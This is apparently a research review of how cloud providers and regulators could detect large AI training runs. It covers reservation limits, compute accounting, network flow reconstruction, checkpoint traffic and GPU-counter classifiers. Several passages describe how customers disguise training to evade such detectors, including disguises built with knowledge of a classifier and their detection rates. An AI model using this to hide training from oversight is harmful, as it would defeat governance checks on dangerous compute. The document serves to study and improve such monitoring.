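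This matters for any reporting rule. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers if the models could aid cyberattacks. According to Lu, each report would have included the existence of the run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP address. In the example, the cloud company is better placed to detect the run, while the reseller has the customer's details. To produce such a report, they would have to match their records, perhaps by machine and rental dates, and their contracts would have to allow it.

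Leasing whole sites raises a similar problem. If the site's owner still operates the machines, the lease resembles a very large bare-metal rental, and the owner keeps its telemetry. If the tenant brings its own staff and takes over the controllers and switches, the owner is effectively a colocation landlord, even if it calls itself a cloud provider. When that tenant is an AI developer, only the developer has detailed records of the training run, and a regulator is again in the position of the outside inspector.

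The chipmaker can also hold telemetry. In December 2025, NVIDIA described an optional service for data center owners that uses an agent to stream readings from each node to a portal NVIDIA hosts. The owner has to install the agent, and NVIDIA says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware.

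## What do contracts, reservations and bills reveal about a training run?

A developer that wants to train a very large model on rented hardware has to book it in advance, because providers rarely have enough idle capacity. The developer needs tens of thousands of accelerators of the same type, since chips that train a model together wait for the slowest one at every step. The accelerators also have to be close together on one fast network and available for weeks or months without a break. From the booking, the provider learns the type, number and location of the chips and the dates they are reserved for.

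Heim and colleagues consider the hardware a customer requests the simplest way to classify a workload. In 2024, they argued that a customer who asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. Such a request isn't conclusive, because a big simulation or a popular chatbot can need the same machines.

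### Short reservations

AWS sells reservations of GPU machines as Capacity Blocks. The customer specifies a machine type, quantity, duration and range of dates, and AWS offers a start time and a price. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a block holds up to 64 machines (512 GPUs, at eight per machine), which AWS automatically places close together. All the accounts in a customer's organization can together reserve at most 256 machines, or 2,048 GPUs, for any one date. When the product launched, AWS (2023) limited a block to 14 days. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* gives a limit of 182 days, and AWS (2026) gives the same six-month limit for its US government regions.

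Google Cloud's equivalent is a reservation in "calendar mode". Each request can cover up to 80 GPU machines or 1,024 TPU chips for up to 90 days, according to *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*. Customers who reserve GPUs must choose "dense" placement, which keeps the machines close together to reduce network delays.

Azure's on-demand reservations are looser. Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservations for Azure Virtual Machines now in public preview* (2021) described them as available for any length of time, with no commitment. Microsoft requires customers to have enough quota, the limit on how much an account can rent, so a customer who wants many GPUs may first have to request an increase. For Azure in China, Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* lists the NC and NV series of GPU machines as eligible, but not the ND series, which Microsoft designs for large training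 clusters. According to Microsoft, Azure's programming interface also includes a "block capacity reservation". This may be closer to the AWS product.

| | AWS Capacity Blocks | Google Cloud calendar mode | Azure on-demand reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 64 machines per block, 256 per organization | 80 GPU machines or 1,024 TPU chips per request | The customer's quota |
| Duration | 1–14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days | 1–90 days | Any length |
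| Notice | From 30 minutes to 8 weeks | At least 87 hours for GPUs, 6 hours for TPUs | None needed |
| Cancellation | No | No | At any time |

A provider may therefore get only a few hours' or days' warning of a medium-sized job, and it doesn't necessarily learn what the job is. Google recommends calendar mode for pre-training, fine-tuning, scientific simulation and short-term increases in inference, and the request form is nearly the same for all of them. But for one older chip, the TPU v5e, the customer must choose between "batch" work, such as training, and "serving", such as inference. Google allows at most eight chips per request for serving, so a customer who wants more in one request has to choose batch.

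The largest training runs need more GPUs than these products allow, so customers on that scale have to negotiate with the provider. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s, almost 19 times as many GPUs as AWS lets one organization hold in Capacity Blocks.

### Long contracts

Google Cloud's *Choose a consumption option* uses a 90-day threshold and directs customers with long-running, large-scale work on closely placed machines to a reservation arranged with Google staff. *Reserve capacity through your account team*, also from Google Cloud, requires these customers to specify details including the machine type, the number of machines, the zone, the start and end times, and which other projects in the organization may use the capacity. Customers can reserve storage in the same request and, for the largest storage pools, choose whether to optimize for reading, writing or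 capacity. Google attaches a formal commitment with a discount to reservations of a year or longer.

Smaller providers work in a similar way. At Nebius, a customer asks a manager for a "capacity block group", and the company assigns the GPUs to a particular InfiniBand fabric, a fast network that joins the machines in a cluster. Nebius therefore knows from the start which of a customer's GPUs can easily work together on one model.

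For the largest customers, the seller may have to build the data center first. In a cluster of 38,000 H100s, the GPUs alone draw about 27 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling add to that. The seller and customer have to agree on a site, a power supply, a network design and delivery dates, often months before any chip is switched on.

Three contracts announced in 2025 show the scale:

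- In September, Nebius disclosed in a regulatory filing that it would supply Microsoft with dedicated GPU capacity from a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. It put the value at about $17.4 billion through 2031.
- In October, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026.
- In November, OpenAI and AWS announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement covering hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs. They planned to have all of the initial capacity in place by the end of 2026.

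The sellers in these cases know without telemetry that the customer could train a very large model. OpenAI and AWS said that the clusters would both serve ChatGPT and train new models. But their seven-year agreement doesn't show when a particular training run starts, how large it is, or whether OpenAI is training at all in a given month. The Nebius contract reveals even less, because Microsoft is itself a cloud provider and can pass the capacity on to someone else.

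### Compute accounting

Once a provider knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, it can estimate how much computation the customer can do with them:

operations = accelerators × peak rate × utilization × time

Utilization here means the share of the peak rate that the workload achieves, not the "GPU utilization" counter. An H100 with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 34% performs about 336 trillion per second. Over ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs 2.6 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 38,200 chips. The bill would show around 83 million GPU-hours, or $165 million even at $2 an hour.

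Heim and colleagues estimated 60,000 H100s for the same period and utilization. Their footnote doesn't give the peak rate they used, but the other numbers imply about 630 trillion operations per second, which matches no standard version of the chip in 16-bit arithmetic. The slower H100, sold as a plug-in card, peaks at about 756 trillion and would bring the number to 50,000. With the usual H100, 60,000 chips would finish in 57 days, or could take the full 90 days at a utilization of only 22%. Heim and colleagues may have allowed for something the footnote doesn't mention, but their stated assumptions give 38,000. A provider that investigated only customers with 60,000 or more H100s would overlook one with 45,000, which is enough for the run.

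With newer chips, a developer needs even fewer. NVIDIA's B300, which AWS offers in Capacity Blocks, peaks at roughly 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the same utilization, about 17,000 of them reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. A provider that screens customers by chip count would have to revise its limit with every new generation of chips.

The European Commission gives AI developers the same formula for estimating their training compute, and calls this approach "hardware-based". If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If the developer uses several types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak rates. An operation counts the same whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

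A developer can measure its utilization, but a provider that has only the bill must assume a figure. In one of the Commission's examples, the published documentation for an image model listed 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 50%, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 operations. That is just above 10^23, which the guidelines use as an indication that a model counts as general-purpose. At a utilization of 40%, the total would be below this threshold.

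The uncertainty is just as great for large runs. At 20% utilization, the average on some of NVIDIA's own clusters, 38,000 H100s perform 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. At 50%, the top of the range that NVIDIA considers healthy, they perform 1.5 × 10^26. A provider with only billing data can't estimate the number of operations within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows developers.

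The bill also covers a different set of activities from those the Commission counts. Developers must count the computation used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples they later discard. They may leave out safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments. Both kinds of work can run on the same machines at the same hourly price. A developer that builds on an existing model must also count the computation that went into the original, which may never have appeared on this provider's bills.

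### What a bill can rule out

Heim and colleagues call the amount of computation available to a customer its "compute budget". The customer may divide this budget among many workloads, so it is an upper bound on the computation any one of them can use.

The simplest version of the budget assumes an average utilization, which a customer with better engineers can exceed. For a firm upper bound, the provider has to assume that every chip always runs at its peak rate and uses a fast number format, such as 8-bit, which doubles the peak rate of an H100 or B300. The table shows how many chips a customer needs for 10^26 operations in 90 days.

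| Chip and number format | At 34% utilization | At the full peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 38,000 | 13,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 19,000 | 6,500 |
| B300, 16-bit | 17,000 | 5,700 |
| B300, 8-bit | 8,400 | 2,900 |

The cautious assumption lowers the H100 limit by a factor of six, but nearly all customers still fall below it. The job on 1,000 H100s in the earlier comparison of cloud services couldn't have exceeded 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, even at the full 8-bit rate, so the provider can tell from the bill alone that it wasn't a 10^26 run. The B300 also supports even faster 4-bit arithmetic, so a provider that expects customers to train in that format needs a B300 limit below the one in the table.

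A customer who holds the Capacity Blocks maximum of 2,048 GPUs for 182 days, all of them B300s, can perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 34% utilization. Reaching 10^26, the former US threshold, would require sustaining 69% of the 8-bit peak for the whole period, well above what NVIDIA considers healthy. The reservation therefore practically rules out a run of that size, but not one at the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Even 2,048 H100s would reach the EU threshold in 182 days.

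A provider can sometimes lower the upper bound by looking at how the machines are connected. If a customer's chips are in four clusters with no fast link between them, a single training run probably used only one cluster, unless the developer can train across sites. But the bound covers only the machines on the bill, and the customer may have other accounts or use other providers.

Machine-hours can also help check the number of operations a developer reports. Suppose it reports 9 × 10^25 operations for a run on 38,200 H100s over 90 days. The implied utilization is 31%, which is plausible, so the bill gives no reason to doubt the report. If the developer had reported 2 × 10^25, the implied utilization would be 7%, and a regulator could reasonably ask why it was so low. The check would not catch a moderate understatement that keeps a run just below a threshold.

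### A laboratory with one contract for everything

The upper bound is least useful for the customers most likely to train the largest models. A laboratory might rent 100,000 B300s for several years and use them for training, research and inference. At 34% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips perform about 6 × 10^26 operations every 90 days, enough for six training runs of 10^26 operations, or for one run on a sixth of the chips.

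In one quarter, the laboratory might train a new model on 20,000 of the chips and use the rest to serve its customers. In the next, it might train only small test models and give the freed chips to its researchers. The bill would be the same in both quarters, and even if the chips stood idle, because customers with large reservations typically pay for the capacity whether they use it or not. Google Cloud's *Capacity overview* states this for calendar mode, and the reservations that Google arranges through its staff work the same way.

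Charges for internet traffic don't help distinguish a text chatbot from a training run. Only the chatbot has to send answers to users, but text takes up too little data to stand out on the bill. A model with one trillion active parameters can process 50 trillion tokens with 10^26 operations, which is about 200 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. Over 90 days, that averages roughly 200 megabits per second. Formatting and encryption add to this, but a laboratory could easily generate more traffic by moving training data in and out of the cluster.

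The way a customer divides its reserved machines among projects or accounts is a better clue. Google Cloud lets a customer share a reservation among up to 100 projects, and AWS lets customers share Capacity Blocks among several accounts. If a laboratory keeps training and inference in separate projects, the provider can see how many machines each one has, and a project that suddenly starts using 20,000 GPUs would stand out. But the customer can also put all its work in one project.

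Providers could also ask customers how they intend to use a large cluster. Heim and colleagues suggest collecting such declarations and comparing them with technical measurements. A long contract would be an obvious place to require these declarations. The provider could then use the bill to identify an impossible declaration, such as a training run larger than the rented chips could perform, but not to detect a false claim that the chips were used only for inference.

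### Microsoft's review of its own records

Microsoft has given an unusually detailed account of an investigation into surveillance, rather than a training run, that used business records instead of customer content. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had collected phone calls of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank on a mass scale and was storing the recordings on Azure, a use that Microsoft's terms forbid. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

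Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees about the first findings on September 25. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft never accessed the Israel Ministry of Defense's content. It examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other records. These supported parts of The Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services.

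The case shows that a provider can find enough in its own records to act against a customer without opening the customer's files. But those records went well beyond bills to include emails and internal documents, which can contain what a customer told Microsoft's staff about its plans. Storage charges can't show whether the stored files are phone calls, and Smith doesn't specify which records provided which evidence.

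Microsoft also knew what to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's reporting had helped the review, and that the newspaper's outside sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. A provider looking for an undeclared training run among thousands of customers would usually have no such report to start from.

SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. A large training run is harder to move this way. A developer that lost access to 38,000 connected GPUs would need another cluster of similar capacity and, unless it already had one under contract, would have to request one from a provider.

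## Can network traffic and job scheduling show that a cluster is training?

A laboratory's chips exchange data differently when they are training a model than when they are answering users' questions, and much of that data passes through the cloud provider's own switches. The provider can't tell the two uses apart from a bill.

In training, a fixed group of accelerators exchanges similar amounts of data at every step, often for weeks. Little of this traffic goes to or from the internet, but the same is true when a cluster serves a text chatbot. To tell the two apart, the provider has to look at which machines exchange data, how much they send, and when.

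### What a training step sends over the network

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters and stores each gradient in 2 bytes. At the end of every step, each copy of the model has 140 GB of gradients to combine with those of the other copies. In a ring exchange, a common method, each copy passes pieces of its gradients to the next copy in the ring. The pieces travel around the ring twice, first to add up the gradients and then to distribute the totals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, give a formula for the volume:

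data sent per copy = 2 × (copies − 1) ÷ copies × size of the gradients

With two copies of the model, each copy sends 140 GB per step. With sixteen, each sends 263 GB, and the figure approaches 280 GB as the number of copies grows. If a copy is split across 64 GPUs, each GPU handles only its part of the model and sends up to 4.4 GB per step.

Sixteen copies of a model, each running on 64 GPUs, use 1,024 GPUs in total. If these are H100s working at 34% of their peak rate, and each step covers 4 million tokens, a step takes about five seconds. A GPU with its own 400-gigabit link needs less than a tenth of a second to send its share of the gradients. The provider would then see a short burst of traffic about every five seconds. Many developers start the exchange before the backward pass has finished, which would make the burst longer and weaker.

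Li and colleagues recorded one GPU's traffic during the training of a 145-billion-parameter model and found that the GPU alternated regularly between sending data and computing. For conventional models, they could calculate in advance which GPUs would exchange data and how much, using only the model's design and the way the developer had divided it among GPUs. A provider has to do the reverse and work out from the traffic what produced it.

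Traffic from mixture-of-experts models is harder to predict because the sub-networks that process a token may be on different machines, so the volumes change with the text. But Li and colleagues found that each expert layer causes two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and that all four are either identical or mirror images of one another. Inference has only the two forward exchanges, so a detector could in principle identify training by looking for the repetition in the backward pass.

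Traffic on a working cluster can be uneven across a server's network ports. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan that a single project used to adapt two models of about 70 billion parameters to medical work. In one job on 64 servers, all eight ports of the busiest server peaked at about 22.6 GB per second. In another job, on 32 servers, six ports peaked at about 18.9 GB per second and the other two at 8. A detector that required equal traffic on every port would have misclassified the second job.

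Gradient synchronization, the one exchange that inference lacks, can take a small share of communication time. Konishi and colleagues ran a training benchmark with a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs. On the GPU they profiled, the pipeline's exchanges took 91% of the time spent in communication operations, and gradient synchronization took about 4%.

### What serving users looks like

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a simple way to tell training from inference. Large-scale training connects thousands of chips, whereas efficient inference needs groups of a few dozen to a few hundred. These inference groups only have to exchange tokens, because copies of a model that serve different users have no gradients to share. Heavy traffic between all the groups in a cluster would therefore suggest training.

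Newer serving systems weaken this distinction. Many process the user's prompt ("prefill") on one set of machines and generate the answer one token at a time ("decode") on another. The first set has to send the second its KV cache, the stored intermediate results that spare the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (2026) that one large prompt can produce several gigabytes of cache. That is about as much as each GPU sends per step in the training example. With thousands of requests at once, the total can reach several terabytes per second.

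Calabria and colleagues' document is a draft of test procedures for network equipment, so these figures describe what engineers expect a network to handle, not what they measured in a particular service. But other work describes similar traffic in services that keep the cache in spare memory on other servers and fetch it when a request arrives. According to *CALVO* (2026), loading the cache over the network can become the bottleneck when many requests share the same long background text.

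Large models also need constant communication within each group during inference. Calabria and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model spread over 96 GPUs in 12 servers, which exchange data every time the model generates a token. These exchanges are also regular, but they repeat much faster than the steps of a large training run. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists AllReduce, which combines gradients in training, among the operations that inference uses when tensor parallelism splits a model across chips. Detecting AllReduce traffic therefore does not by itself show that a cluster is training.

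Volume is therefore a poor way to tell training from inference, but timing, message size and direction may still help. Training repeats the same exchanges on a schedule, while cache transfers happen whenever the system finishes processing a prompt, so their timing depends on user demand. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) puts the exchanges of a mixture-of-experts model during inference at a few megabytes each and describes training traffic as medium to large flows.

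Cache data flows mostly one way, from the prefill machines to the decode machines. With pipeline parallelism, inference traffic also flows mostly one way, because each block of layers sends its results forward and no gradients come back. In training, each block also receives gradients of about the same size as the results it sent. A provider with flow records could compare the volumes in the two directions.

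The network's layout may one day give the provider another clue about whether a cluster is training. *MoSE* (2026) proposes an optical network that can rearrange its links. It would add direct links between prefill and decode machines when cache traffic dominates, and spread the links evenly when training traffic does. The operator would know which layout was in use. Reinforcement learning would be harder to identify this way, because it alternates between generating text and training on it.

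### Reconstructing a training run from flow records

Ordinary switch counters are too coarse for most of these comparisons. Konishi and colleagues couldn't assign their switches' totals to individual jobs because a six-server job shared switches with one of the jobs they wanted to measure. Each reading also covered about a minute, which hid the bursts within a training step.

LLMPrism, which Jiang and colleagues built with co-authors at Huawei Cloud, uses flow records instead. The switches mirror the relevant parts of packets, so the records also include each flow's start time and duration. LLMPrism has run on a production training platform since October 2024 and works in three stages.

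LLMPrism first sorts the GPUs into jobs. If two GPUs exchange data, it assigns them to the same job, along with any others that either one exchanges data with. Traffic inside a server doesn't pass through the switches, so some jobs first appear as several unconnected groups. LLMPrism joins groups that occupy exactly the same servers. From one minute of traffic, it found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed the result with the users.

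The second stage identifies how each job divides its work. LLMPrism uses the longer gaps in traffic to separate training steps, then compares the flows within each step. It labels a pair of GPUs as pipeline parallel if all the flows between them have the same size, and as data parallel if the sizes vary. Some data-parallel pairs look like pipeline pairs at first, and LLMPrism corrects them using the rule that if GPU A shares gradients with B, and B shares gradients with C, then A must share them with C.

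Jiang and colleagues tested this stage on five 1,024-GPU jobs whose configurations they knew. LLMPrism labeled every pair correctly from one minute of traffic. Without the correction, it labeled 96% of pairs correctly from one minute of traffic and 99.6% from ten minutes.

In the third stage, LLMPrism reconstructs the timing of each GPU's steps, treating the end of each gradient exchange as the end of a step. Jiang and colleagues checked this timing against a profile recorded by the training software for one 1,024-GPU job and found an error within 0.3%. An error of 0.3% would be about 15 milliseconds in a five-second step.

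A provider could also use the ring formula to estimate the model's size from its traffic. In the 70-billion-parameter example with 16 copies, the flow records would show each GPU sending about 4.1 GB of gradients per step. Multiplying that by the 64 GPUs in a copy and correcting for the two trips around the ring gives 140 GB of gradients, or 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. The provider would have to guess the number format, and guessing 4 bytes instead of 2 would halve the estimate. It would also need the number of tokens in each step to calculate the total compute.

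LLMPrism assumes every job is a training job, which is its main weakness for a provider that wants to detect training. Its 100% accuracy is for identifying which GPUs work together and how they divide the work, not whether they are training. The tests included only training jobs, so the results don't include a false-positive rate for inference.

LLMPrism would probably mistake a serving system for a training job. It would group the prefill and decode machines into one job because they exchange data. It has only two labels for each pair of GPUs, and cache transfers of varying sizes would fit its definition of data parallelism. The timing of the reconstructed steps might reveal the error, because training steps normally take almost the same time, while user requests arrive irregularly. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well network traffic alone separates training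 from inference.

### Traffic that never reaches the switches

Most of a training job's traffic may stay inside its servers. Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism, which developers usually confine to one server, accounted for more than 99% of the traffic volume in their experiments. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) models several ways of dividing a large model and assumes that from 80% to more than 95% of the traffic stays inside the server.

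The measurements on the Japanese cluster fall in a similar range. When network traffic peaked in the 64-server job, each GPU on the busiest server was exchanging about 502 GB per second over NVLink and 22.6 GB per second through its network port. In the 32-server job, the figures were about 115 for NVLink and at most 18.9 for the network port. So the switches carried about 4% of the traffic in the 64-server job and 14% in the 32-server job.

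Racks that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink will hide more of this traffic. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a whole copy of the model fits in one rack, so its pipeline traffic no longer reaches the ordinary network. LLMPrism would have less traffic to analyze, but the rest would be mainly gradient synchronization, which is the most useful part for detecting training. If a served model also fits in one rack, its internal exchanges stay off the ordinary network too. Large, regular exchanges among many racks might then be stronger evidence of training than they are today, though cache transfers between racks would still make training harder to distinguish from serving.

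Small training jobs could be undetectable from network traffic. In a benchmark, Konishi and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on a single server in 28 minutes. Such a job needs no traffic between servers except to load the data and save the result. Jobs nine times as large can stay hidden inside a 72-GPU rack.

The switches inside these racks supply telemetry, but LLMPrism needs records of which GPUs exchanged data and how large each flow was. Per-port totals would show only how busy the links were.

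### Starts, long allocations and restarts

A large training job can't begin until all its machines are ready. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a South Korean company that makes cluster management software, shows what this looks like from outside the training software. It analyzes the pre-training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter language model, on 60 servers with a total of 480 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. At each start, the servers spent about half an hour reading the model and its training data from storage, at an average of 150 GB per second, while the GPUs did little. Storage traffic then fell to almost nothing because the servers kept the data in memory. Once, after engineers had replaced some hardware, an expired license kept servers out of the pool, so the job couldn't get all 60 and its attempts to restart failed for hours.

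*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also lists sudden, simultaneous changes across many chips as a possible sign of training, but warns that a developer could probably disguise them by giving up a little performance. Serving systems also load models from storage, but they can add servers a few at a time as demand grows, so a simultaneous start is less typical of them.

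A long allocation is a weaker sign of training, because serving large models also requires one, as *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) notes. A training run that lasts for months also usually appears as several jobs. Jobs on 60 servers occupied Lablup's cluster for about 97% of the time, but the longest lasted only 9.3 days. The logs contain 224 multi-server sessions over 73 days, and many of these sessions failed before training began. On the Japanese cluster, only 13.6% of the jobs with 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week.

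A provider that searched its records for a single job lasting three months would therefore miss both projects. It would have to recognize successive jobs as parts of one run, for example by noticing that they use nearly the same machines. Matching jobs this way was easy on Lablup's cluster, which had only three spare servers, but would be harder in a large cloud with thousands of interchangeable ones. The provider can at least ignore most jobs. On the Japanese cluster, jobs with 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of the total but used 73% of the GPU time.

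A provider can learn more about a job from how it restarts. Deng and colleagues note that when one machine stops responding during training, the stall can spread through the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. Lablup calculated an average of 56 hours between abnormal stops, each of which forced the whole job to restart from its last saved state. The provider would see 60 servers go idle together, read from storage for half an hour, and then resume their earlier pattern of activity. In a serving system with many independent copies of a model, a broken machine should stop only the copy that was using it.

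Developers also restart training for reasons other than failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that months-long pre-training runs often stop so engineers can install new code. *BootSeer* (2025) adds that developers stop jobs when a new idea isn't working or a more important job needs the machines. On the Japanese cluster, jobs that users canceled used 73.5% of GPU time, while jobs that failed used 0.3%. A provider that looked only for failures would miss most of these stops.

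### Checkpoints

Developers training a model regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimizer's data, so they can resume after an interruption. Inference doesn't change the weights, so developers have no similar reason to keep saving them while serving a model.

Lablup found the checkpoints from storage traffic alone. Its software recorded a checkpoint whenever the servers together wrote more than 20 GB per second, and it counted 523 in 55 days. GPU utilization stayed above 99% during stable training and dipped briefly at each checkpoint. The intervals between checkpoints were regular within each phase but changed when the developers moved to longer texts.

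| Phase of training | Checkpoints detected | Typical interval | Time per save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on texts of about 4,000 tokens | 466 | 2 hours 14 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Texts of about 32,000 tokens | 36 | 3 hours 19 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Texts of about 100,000 tokens | 21 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 30 seconds |

Lablup took most of its readings inside the servers, but the volume of data the storage system received matched the volume the servers sent. A provider that supplies the storage could therefore detect the same pattern without access to the customer's machines. Lablup doesn't report how many checkpoints this method missed or how many other writes it wrongly counted as checkpoints. Large simulations also save their state at intervals, so the pattern is stronger evidence against inference than it is for training.

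The provider can also estimate the model's size from the size of its checkpoints. Each save on Lablup's cluster wrote about 1,295 GB. Training software commonly saves 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, including the optimizer's data, so the model would have 93 to 108 billion parameters. Solar Open has 102 billion parameters, which is within this range.

But Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 12 billion of its parameters for each token. Its developers trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule. A provider that somehow knew the number of tokens but used the full parameter count from the checkpoints would estimate 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is more than eight times too high and above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The provider would have reason to doubt that estimate if it checked the customer's bill, because 480 B200s working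 at 34% of their 16-bit peak would need more than a year for that many operations.

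## How well do chip counters and electrical current separate training from inference?

A training job on a single server may send almost nothing through the provider's switches, but it still affects the chip's power, memory use and temperature. An early public test of such readings used the MIT Supercloud, a cluster whose GPU nodes held two V100s each. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 jobs that trained ten kinds of neural network in 26 variants. Their best classifier identified the right variant 93% of the time from one minute of readings. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, reached about 95% by summarizing each job from start to finish. They split the data by GPU rather than by job, so recordings of the same job from different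 GPUs may have appeared in both the training and test sets, which may have raised the score. The jobs were small, and nobody had disguised them. All of them were training jobs, so the experiments couldn't show whether chip readings separate training from inference.

### Nine counters, read once a second

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a direct test of that question. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They tried to disguise the training in 421 of the training runs.

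The researchers read nine NVML counters once a second: "GPU utilization", memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the server. For each 30-second window, they calculated 166 features, including averages, how much each reading varied, and whether it repeated at regular intervals. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then labeled the window as training or not.

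The forest labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate), which could mean many false alarms across a large fleet. These figures are for individual windows, and a provider can watch a job for days and react only after many positive windows. Waiting would remove occasional errors but wouldn't help with a harmless workload that consistently resembles training.

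The false-positive rate is hard to reconcile with the 100% accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari also report on new, undisguised runs. They disguised only training runs, so all the false positives must come from undisguised work. One possible explanation is that learning from disguised examples made the classifier more likely to mistake real inference for training.

A provider can't distinguish training from other work by arithmetic intensity alone, which is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured it on an H100 for 286 configurations of work other than training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training. The classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time.

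### New chips and unforeseen disguises

Providers install new chips every year, so a classifier that worked only on the GPU models it had learned from would soon be out of date. Rahman and Tajdari therefore trained their classifier on data from eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on the B200 and 100% accurate on each of the other eight. Learning from a variety of models seems to have been important, since classifiers that learned from a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data center chips.

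The researchers tested disguises in a similar way, because a customer hiding training may use a method that nobody has recorded. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise and let the classifier learn from each round. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The more informative test is to leave out the examples of one family and measure how often the classifier still catches it.

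| Kind of disguise, unseen by the classifier | Families | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, designed without inside knowledge | 14 | 59–100%, about 94% on average |
| Several GPUs in one server | 4 | At least 99.6% |
| Designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier | 2 | 43% and 87% |

The 43% figure is for low-rank adaptation (LoRA) mixed with inference. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Because LoRA needs an existing model to start from, this result is somewhat less worrying for a provider looking for very large pre-training runs. The 87% figure is for training that updates the whole model, which is closer to pre-training.

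The result for several GPUs is the most encouraging one for detecting large training runs, but it comes from servers with at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it partly to the distinctive NVLink traffic between GPUs that train together. None of their nine counters measures that traffic, so the classifier can only have detected indirect effects, such as changes in power while a chip waits for data. They expect training across many servers to be distinctive too, but didn't test it. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters.

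The inference runs didn't include a service that answers many users at once, which is what a cloud provider would most often have to tell apart from training. The disguises were also limited to changes in PyTorch, a common framework for AI software. A customer who wrote custom programs for the GPU might disguise a workload better.

Another of their measurements suggests that a provider could catch more disguises by metering the whole server's power. They plugged a desktop computer into a power meter and compared its total power with what the GPU reported. The rest of the computer used 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts for some of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. GPU counters don't show this extra work.

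### Does training have to use more energy?

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the hardest sign of training to hide, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it. A customer who trains a model can spread this computation over time but can't avoid it.

The argument is right for a fixed number of tokens, but a provider reading chip counters doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. Suppose an H100 performs 290 trillion operations per second on a model with 70 billion parameters. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, so the chip can train on about 690 tokens per second. Processing users' prompts takes 2, so it can process about 2,070 tokens per second. The chip does the same amount of arithmetic per second in both cases and may well draw similar power, so the provider can't tell from the energy total which job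 it did.

Knowing the token count wouldn't be enough either, because the ratio of three applies to arithmetic. A chip that generates text also spends a lot of energy fetching the model's weights from memory. It fetches them once for each step and uses them for every request in the batch. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, describe the energy for each generated token as a sum of four parts:

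energy per token = fixed cost + a × (size of weights ÷ requests in the batch) + b × (stored context) + c × (time per token)

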